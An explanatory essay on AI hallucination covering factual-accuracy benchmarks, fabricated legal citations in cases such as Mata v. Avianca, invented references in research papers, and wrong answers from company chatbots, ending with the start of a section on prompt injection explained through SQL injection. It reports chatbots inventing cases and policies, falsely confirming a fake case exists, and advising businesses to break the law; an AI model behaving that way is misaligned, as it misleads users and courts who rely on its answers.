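Some benchmarks now penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one with difficult factual questions that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, on the updated version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The update removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement was probably larger.

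The "hallucination rate" in the same results is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so it measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but that figure and its score of 46 imply that it got about 22% of all questions wrong, a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

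Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how much errors matter. Fable leads 68 to 59 when errors aren't penalized, but Carbon would lead roughly 45 to 2 if each error lost three points.

These questions test what a model can recall. With web search, the problem nearly disappears on easy questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% on SimpleQA with search. The paper introduces a harder test of 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research papers and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Except in programming, models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counted as hallucinated if the source was wrong or did not support it. Programming answers counted as hallucinated if they used software packages or functions that don't exist.

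| Model | Hallucination rate without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Both models have since been superseded, and Fan and colleagues chose questions that call for obscure details, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The pattern of errors is more informative. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong or non-existent reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the cited source supported. A user who checks only that a source exists would miss most of these errors.

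Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item has left some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess seem worthwhile.

### Legal research tools

The best-known test of hallucination in a professional product covered AI legal research tools, which some vendors had promoted as avoiding hallucinations because they retrieve real legal documents before answering. In a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.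 GPT-4 without retrieval did worse, but the tools still hallucinated far more often than the advertising suggested.

The tools have changed since then, so these figures are out of date. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from the same study and put a sample of the 250 to general-purpose models. With search, 33.0% of Opus 4.5's claims failed, compared with 44.8% without it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search made no real difference (35.6% with, 33.5% without). The similarity to the earlier 33% is a coincidence, because Magesh and colleagues counted answers, while Fan and colleagues counted individual claims, and an answer may contain many claims. The newer test shows that, in early 2026, web access alone had not made strong models reliable on legal questions.

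Grading in this field is becoming stricter. Artificial Analysis now runs a benchmark of 120 legal tasks, built with the legal AI company Harvey. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### How much is missing knowledge and how much is a choice

"Missing knowledge" can mean that a model lacks a fact, or that researchers lack a method for making the model recognise that it lacks the fact and abstain. Only the missing method is a knowledge bottleneck. Developers can't give a model everyone's birthday, but they don't need to, because the model can decline to answer.

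The clearest evidence on the split is a rerun of the SimpleQA comparison in the *Nature* article. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
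| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini do about equally well, so their knowledge is roughly equal. Without that instruction, their results differ mostly because GPT-5-mini abstains more often. When allowed to abstain, GPT-5-mini avoided almost three-quarters of the errors it made when guessing, while its share of right answers fell by 5.8 percentage points. It avoided nearly ten errors for each right answer lost. That is an excellent trade for a lawyer or a doctor, though someone taking a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers might prefer o4-mini.

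The remaining quarter is harder to explain as a choice. GPT-5-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. In the experiment with four frontier models, Kalai and colleagues told the models that each error would lose them the equivalent of three or nine points, and every model still scored below zero. Each would have done better by declining every question. If the only problem were willingness to answer, stating the penalty should have fixed it. The models also seem to be overconfident, and nobody has a reliable way to correct that through training. Years of training that rewarded guessing may have contributed, so even this part may not be purely a gap in knowledge.

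Some falsehoods also remain because preventing them takes more computation. Answering twice and comparing the answers reduces errors, but it takes three runs of the model instead of one. The unsupported claims in *HalluHard* seem similar, since Fan and colleagues expect more computation and fuller reading of the sources to help. They are less hopeful about errors on obscure facts, because new facts appear all the time.

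For short factual questions, most wrong answers seem to come from a trade-off between answering and declining, which developers can adjust. A smaller share seems to come from developers not knowing how to make a model's confidence reliable. The estimate that the trade-off accounts for three-quarters of wrong answers comes from one small model on one benchmark. The proportion is probably lower for long answers, where a model can't simply decline the whole task because it is unsure of one detail.

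Deployers also have some control. Kalai and colleagues note that wrongly expanding an acronym does less harm than misstating a lift's capacity limit, so no single confidence threshold suits every product. When they stated a higher threshold in the question, the four models abstained more in all cases but one. A company that offers a model to lawyers could put a strict threshold in its system prompt, but it would have to accept more "I don't know" answers than a competitor's product gives.

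## Invented citations in court filings and published reports

Courts have produced the best record of harm from hallucination, because judges can check whether a cited precedent exists and they write down what they find. Many of these cases are therefore documented well enough to identify what would have kept the false citation from reaching the judge.

### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because it was filed after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

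Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how Schwartz did his research. Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from relatives and the press and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, Castel wrote, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

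Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked its style but not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of those cases. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief.

Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision, but when he entered the citation for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, he found nothing. Castel could not tell whether he did this before the first filing or only before a later one. Schwartz testified that he thought ChatGPT must have found its cases somewhere, and that they might be unpublished or hard to access. But the citation for *Varghese* was to the Federal Reporter, which consists of published decisions, so he should have been alarmed when he couldn't find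 it.

The court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions. On 25 April they submitted excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. The *Varghese* excerpt begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He first suggested that this answer had misled him, but later said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel counted these shifting accounts against him. The lawyers did not admit that the cases were fake until 25 May.

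Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. He imposed the penalty under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who submits a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he needed to find bad faith, and he found much of it in how the lawyers behaved after Avianca's warning. If they had promptly admitted what they had done, he wrote, the record would look "quite different".

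In 2023 nobody knew how to stop ChatGPT from inventing cases, but the incident was preventable because looking up a citation was free and took minutes. Schwartz did not know that a chatbot could fabricate a case, although researchers had already documented this. Asking the chatbot to check its own work was no substitute for a lookup. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations in the age of language models, found that models averaged 38% accuracy when judging whether citations were valid, and that most did worse than random guessing.

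### Who gets caught

In spring 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, began collecting cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings. His database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database therefore misses invented precedents that nobody looked up and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. It also covers the United States better than other countries, because American court records are easier to search.

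Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined the American cases up to October 2025, of which 160 involved people without a lawyer and 114 involved lawyers. Half of the law firms were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession, so these figures don't prove that small firms are more careless. Small firms may also have less money for databases and fewer colleagues to check a draft.

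A free lookup would also help people without a lawyer, but only if they know to do one and understand what a missing result means. Even Schwartz, with about 30 years in litigation, explained the missing result away. For people without a lawyer, a chatbot that looked up each case before showing it would probably prevent more harm than a warning would, but the developer or deployer would have to choose to add that check.

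Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, is more worried. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October. *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports Lee as saying that these may be a small fraction of the total because many lower-court decisions are never published. Both could be right, since 2,334 cases is a small number compared with all the lawsuits in the world, but could also be a small part of the true total.

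### Why the count fell in 2026

Charlotin's quarterly figures, as Robert reports them, fell throughout 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. AI use in litigation doesn't seem to be falling. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. If more people are using AI and judges are finding fewer invented cases, the tools or the way people use them has probably improved.

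Some of the decline, however, reflects a delay in adding cases to the database. If Charlotin had counted cases by the date he added them, the database would have held 2,217 at the end of September (2,334 − 117). But Vaquill (2026), a company that blogs about legal AI, found only 2,184 listed on 10 October. The quarterly counts must therefore use the date of the court's decision, and Charlotin must have added at least 33 decisions from before October in the six weeks after Vaquill's count.

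The delay was probably longer in the spring. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May. Courts had issued about 1,630 such decisions by then, based on the November figures and assuming an even pace within the second quarter, so roughly 175 were still missing. If 175 recent decisions are missing now, the true total since 1 October is about 290, or 5.4 a day, and there has been no decline. If only a few dozen are missing, the decline is real but smaller than it looks. The fourth-quarter figure is therefore not much use yet. The fall from 462 to 376 is more reliable because those decisions are older, though late additions could shrink it too. Judges also rule weeks or months after a filing, so any improvement in the tools would take time to appear in these figures.

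Sanctions are another possible cause. Courts had been fining lawyers since 2023 while the number of cases kept growing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges. In that case, *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court imposed a $2,500 sanction on a lawyer who had filed hallucinated citations and then answered its questions evasively (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). Judges are gentler with people who have no lawyer. *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on them. If fear of sanctions were the main cause of the decline, lawyers' cases should have fallen much faster than those of people representing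 themselves. The quarterly totals don't separate the two groups, so they can't show whether this happened.

Citation checkers have also spread. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup page takes one citation at a time. Its service for software developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations, and users can also connect its case database to several AI assistants. Charlotin offers his own checker, so he has some stake in the view that tools help, though he may still be right. The phrase "better models and tools" combines two different things. A better model hallucinates less often, while a checker catches invented cases even if the model produces as many as before. The Free Law Project launched its bulk checker in 2024, well before the number of cases peaked, so having a checker available was not enough unless people used it or a company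 built it into the product.

The count could also be falling because the errors have become harder to spot. In the *HalluHard* test, a model with web search mostly cited real papers but still often claimed more than they supported. The equivalent in a legal brief is a real case that does not say what the lawyer claims. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit had already noticed a shift towards false quotations and misstatements of law. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

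Looking up a citation can't catch those mistakes because the case exists. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware on 13 November. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, a lawyer filed a new version without the quotation marks, but it still misdescribed the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. Someone needed to read the cited decisions, which takes much longer than checking that they exist.

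Charlotin is probably right that better models and tools have reduced the number of wholly invented cases, although his figures can't show by how much. It is much less certain that judges now read fewer false statements about the law, because a misdescribed case enters his database only if somebody reads the original closely enough to object.

### Prosecutors, witnesses and specialist products

On 29 October 2026, the English High Court gave judgment in a case about whether prosecutors should continue to prosecute a 14-year-old boy over something that allegedly happened when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes how a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided in April to continue the prosecution. Her written reasons referred three times to a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*. A chief prosecutor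 confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the false citation only after the CPS sent them her reasons in October.

The prosecutor said she had meant a different, real decision from 15 years earlier. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome. As far as the judges could see, the harm was therefore limited to wasted time and some loss of trust, but it could have been much worse in a decision about whether to prosecute a child.

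The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use a chatbot, and she might not have thought of a policy on chatbots. The search company had put a language model's output where people expect links. She had the same duty to check the citation either way. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court had told lawyers to verify AI research against authoritative sources, including the National Archives' database of judgments. It compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or for information from an internet search. A search of that database in April would have revealed the problem six months earlier.

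*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) points out that the CPS had also relied on two non-existent authorities in an earlier extradition case. Managers then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems, Legal Futures reports. This suggests that a generally competent lawyer can make the mistake, so a system that depends on everyone remembering to check will sometimes fail. Software that looked up every citation before a document left the office would be more dependable.

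Lawyers have also used ChatGPT to summarise the facts of a case. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over a brief in a murder appeal, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post. He had given ChatGPT a transcript and other material, expecting "a bulletproof summary", but it made up witnesses and police testimony. His client was serving a life sentence. A citation checker would not have caught this, but the lawyer could have searched the transcript for each witness's name.

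Specialist products can create a different kind of false confidence. Of the 34 cases involving American lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample that named the tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved AI tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from LexisNexis. That fits the earlier finding that specialist legal tools hallucinate too. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that non-existent authorities had appeared in eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI mistakenly believed that her legal platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself.

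She could have prevented the error by looking up the cases, just as Schwartz could have. But unlike Schwartz, she knew that citations needed checking and thought the software had done it. A plain label on each citation showing whether the product had found it in a database might have been enough. The vendor could have added one without knowing how to stop a model from hallucinating.

### References in research papers

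Scientists also cite sources that don't exist, and on a far larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers first searched for each title in two large indexes of scholarly work, which matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed items that were not academic references, such as news articles. The researchers cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, after which 1.54% remained unmatched. They looked for those in Google Scholar and kept the ones they still could not verify.

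An unmatched reference is not necessarily an invention. It may be an obscure book or contain a badly garbled title. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to label individual references as fake. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so they used that period as a baseline for ordinary errors and counted only the excess above it. In symbols,

estimated inventions = references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT).

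By August 2025, the excess was as follows.

| Source of papers | Estimated invented share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, if the trend through August continued to December. Zhao and colleagues call this conservative because they counted only non-existent titles, not real titles with the wrong authors or real papers that don't support the claim. However, they attribute the whole excess to language models, and the evidence for this is good but indirect. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, and so did fields where such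 writing was more common.

This total counts individual references, while Charlotin's 2,334 counts court decisions, so the two can't be compared. The trends can't be compared either. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, but their data end in August 2025, before the decline in court cases began.

Papers in which at least half the references were unmatched remained rare, but many more had one or a few. Researchers probably ask a model for references, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and don't check them all. *GhostCite* tested 13 models, and all of them invented citations, at rates from 14% to 95%. Yet it also checked 2.2 million citations in papers from leading AI and security conferences and flagged only 2,530, or about 0.1%, as possible problems. Authors either remove most of the invented citations or still find most of their references in other ways.

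Existing safeguards miss many invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass arXiv's moderation, which was never meant to check bibliographies. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Peer reviewers judge the argument and may have little reason to look up every reference, whereas an opposing lawyer in a court case benefits from finding a fake one.

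Here too a lookup would have worked, and a journal could automate it at submission with much the same indexes the researchers used. Zhao and colleagues consider citation checking one of the easiest problems in detecting hallucinations, because a title is a discrete item and the databases already exist. Checking may become harder, though, because Google Scholar now contains a growing number of entries for nonexistent works, picked up from the reference lists of other papers. A researcher who searches for an invented title may find it there and conclude that it is real. Legal databases have a similar problem, because judges quote fake citations when they condemn them. LexisNexis has put a warning on such decisions since 2023 and changed the warning's wording in 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

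Consultants' reports have even fewer safeguards, since often no opponent or peer reviewer checks them. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a report of about A$440,000 that cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed the false citations after the government had published the report. Deloitte's staff could have found them with the same kind of search that Schwartz ran for *Varghese*. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model.

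## Wrong answers from company chatbots: the Air Canada ruling and later cases

A customer who asks a company's chatbot about the company's own rules has no independent source to check the answer against, unlike a lawyer, who can look up a doubtful precedent in a separate database. The best-known case of this kind is a small claim against Air Canada. Journalists and lawyers often cite it as a hallucination, although the chatbot probably wasn't a language model.

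### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), quotes a screenshot of the reply.

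The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated the opposite, that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee said whether Moffatt could apply later. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and a return ticket five days later for $845.38. He applied for the discount on 17 November.

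Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for months. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal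 entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is Rivers's, although many retellings attribute that argument to the airline.

Rivers ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but did not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

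He calculated that Moffatt should have paid $979.48 with the discount instead of $1,630.36, and awarded the difference, $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (Both totals contain a $10 slip. The ticket prices add up to $1,640.36 and the discounted fares to $969.48, so Moffatt received $20 too little.)

### Why it may not have been a hallucination

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers did not need to know to decide the case. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it could still have been a language model, since a Twitter bot was already using GPT-3 that September. The best evidence is an Air Canada spokesperson's statement in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available". Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who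 had discussed hallucinations in his commentary on the ruling, later added a note that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI.

The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* describes the most likely alternative. Many older chatbots look for keywords in a question and return a reply that an employee wrote in advance. If Air Canada's chatbot worked this way, the 90-day sentence came from a badly written or outdated script, and no unsolved AI problem was involved. The airline could have found the mistake by comparing its scripts with its policy page and corrected it by editing one sentence, but it did not.

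The reply reads like a script because it names a particular form, puts some words in bold and links to the right page. A language model with access to the airline's documents could do the same, so the style is only weak evidence that the reply was scripted.

Air Canada's records from November 2022 could settle whether the chatbot hallucinated. If its settings contained the 90-day sentence as a stored reply, it did not. Chat logs would be nearly as good as evidence, because a scripted chatbot gives every customer the same words, while a language model usually varies them. If earlier versions of the bereavement page show that the airline once accepted late applications, the script was merely out of date. Even if the airline used a language model, the model might have accurately repeated an old document, and in that case the remedy would have been to replace the document.

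The spokesperson's statement was not sworn evidence, but the airline had little reason to invent it, since an uncorrected script is at least as embarrassing as a hallucination. Even so, in July 2026 PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presented the case as an AI chatbot's "fabricated" policy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the fare among the harms from AI errors. Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so the ruling is good evidence that a company can be liable for its chatbot's answers, though it does little to show that hallucination harmed anyone.

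### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding program made by Anysphere, found that switching between computers logged them out. When they emailed customer support, "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist.

Hallucination was well documented by then, and Anysphere, whose product relies on language models, almost certainly knew about it. The Air Canada ruling was also more than a year old and had been widely discussed as a warning about chatbots. Anysphere could have had an employee read each reply, or limited the bot to quoting published policies and passing other questions to staff.

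Customers had much less information to help them spot the mistake. The email had a human name on it, and a company may well introduce a policy before it updates its website. The mistake became known after a user posted about the logouts on Hacker News and Reddit, where Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell eventually replied that the policy did not exist.

The false answer also hid a real bug. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, the logouts seem to have come from a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Customers had no reason to report a bug if they believed Sam, so the bot could have delayed the repair.

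Customers lost time, and Anysphere reportedly lost subscriptions. The company refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI-written support emails, but continued to use AI as the first filter for them. A label warns customers that an answer may be wrong, but they still need some way to find the right one. By December, Truell said that the company had automated about 80% of its own employees' support tickets (Fortune, 2025).

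### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand its rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024, reporters found that it gave wrong answers to basic questions. According to THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom that took part in the investigation, the bot replied that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Businesses are not allowed to take tips or refuse cash, and landlords may turn away tenants with vouchers only in rare circumstances.

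The city knew about the risk. Its page already had a note that the bot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". At a panel that March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." A partner at the firm that helped build the tool told the same audience to "expect some bumps". Nobody could make the bot reliable on every question, but city staff could have tested it on tips, cash and housing vouchers before offering it to the public.

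The Associated Press reported in *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged some answers were wrong but kept the bot online. The city added a more prominent warning to double-check answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

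Business owners could check the bot's answers more easily than Cursor's customers could check theirs, because the law is public and the bot provided links. But they had come to the bot to avoid searching the law. Some of the errors also favored them. An employer who is told he may keep his workers' tips has little incentive to check, and the workers may never see the answer.

The newsrooms documented false answers but no case of a business acting on one. Under the strict definition of an incident, the clearest loss is therefore the public money spent on the bot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) puts the cost of its foundations alone at nearly $600,000. Under Adams, the city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would answer. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. The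 city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, almost two years after the first reports.

### Cases from 2026

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors. Its chatbot had falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The court held the doctors responsible regardless of what data the chatbot had learned from or drawn on, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

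The doctors knew their own qualifications, so they could have supplied a fixed answer to any question about them. Patients could perhaps have looked the doctors up, but few people expect a clinic to be wrong about its own staff. A consumer association brought the case, so no patient had to prove a loss or pay for a lawsuit. The court ordered an end to the false claims but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

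More recently, *人民直击｜AI客服的承诺，算数吗？* ("Do an AI agent's promises count?"), published on 2 November 2026 by the Chinese news site 人民网, described a complaint about a used car priced at 28,700 yuan. The seller's AI agent had told the buyer that the price included the ownership transfer and registration fees. At the sale, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. The China Consumers Association included the complaint among its typical cases for 2026.

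As with Air Canada, it is unclear whether this was a hallucination. The agent may have invented the inclusive price or repeated an old offer. It may also have been right, and the salesperson may have added a fee the buyer did not owe. The buyer could not tell which explanation was true and faced the same demand in each case.

### Who can check the answer

Lawyers at Pinsent Masons concluded that the tribunal in the Air Canada case thought the airline was better placed than a customer to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Moffatt could have clicked the link and read the policy in a minute, about as long as Schwartz would have needed to look up *Varghese*. Schwartz could have checked an independent source, but Moffatt would have found two conflicting statements from the same airline, with no obvious way to tell which one it would honour.

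Google argued the opposite in a case about its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It said that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that the Regional Court of Munich rejected Google's defence on 9 June 2026. Even if some readers had checked the sources, the publishers would still have been harmed because others didn't.

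Access to a human employee may help. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California will have to try to connect chatbot customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This will mostly help customers who already suspect that an answer is wrong or incomplete. Moffatt spoke to an employee on the same day as the chatbot's reply and still did not learn about the mistake.

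Deployers have better options because they know their own policies and control what the chatbot's output can trigger. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who got an 80% discount code from a shop's chatbot. The shop's ordering system rejected the code, and the owner later cancelled the order and refunded the customer's deposit. Because the chatbot could not make the code valid, the shop avoided a large loss even though the model had failed.

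That safeguard doesn't help a customer who spends money because of a false answer. For refunds, prices and legal duties, a company can have employees write the answers and limit the software to choosing among them. The chatbot would then handle fewer questions and might still choose the wrong answer, but it could not invent a policy. McMillan suggests that companies consider a simple rule-based chatbot as a safer option. Air Canada's chatbot was probably that kind and still gave a wrong answer, so somebody also has to keep the answers up to date.

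## Why models mistake data for instructions

A company's assistant reads emails, web pages and documents that strangers write and the company cannot control. If one of these texts contains an instruction, the model may follow it, because it receives the text and its real instructions as a single sequence of tokens, with nothing to enforce a boundary between them.

### A library search and a colleague's email

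SQL injection, the older attack on databases, arises from a similar confusion. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search by author, and its programmer builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A search for Smith produces this command:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. A search for O'Brien produces this:

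`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'`

The apostrophe closes the name after the letter O. The database treats the remaining letters as part of the command, can't interpret them and returns an error. This error is accidental, but an attacker would use the same flaw deliberately by typing something that the database could interpret as a command.

A parameterised query prevents both the error and the attack. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder,

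`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

and the program sends the name separately. The database works out what the command does without looking at the name, so anything a visitor types can only be a name to search for.

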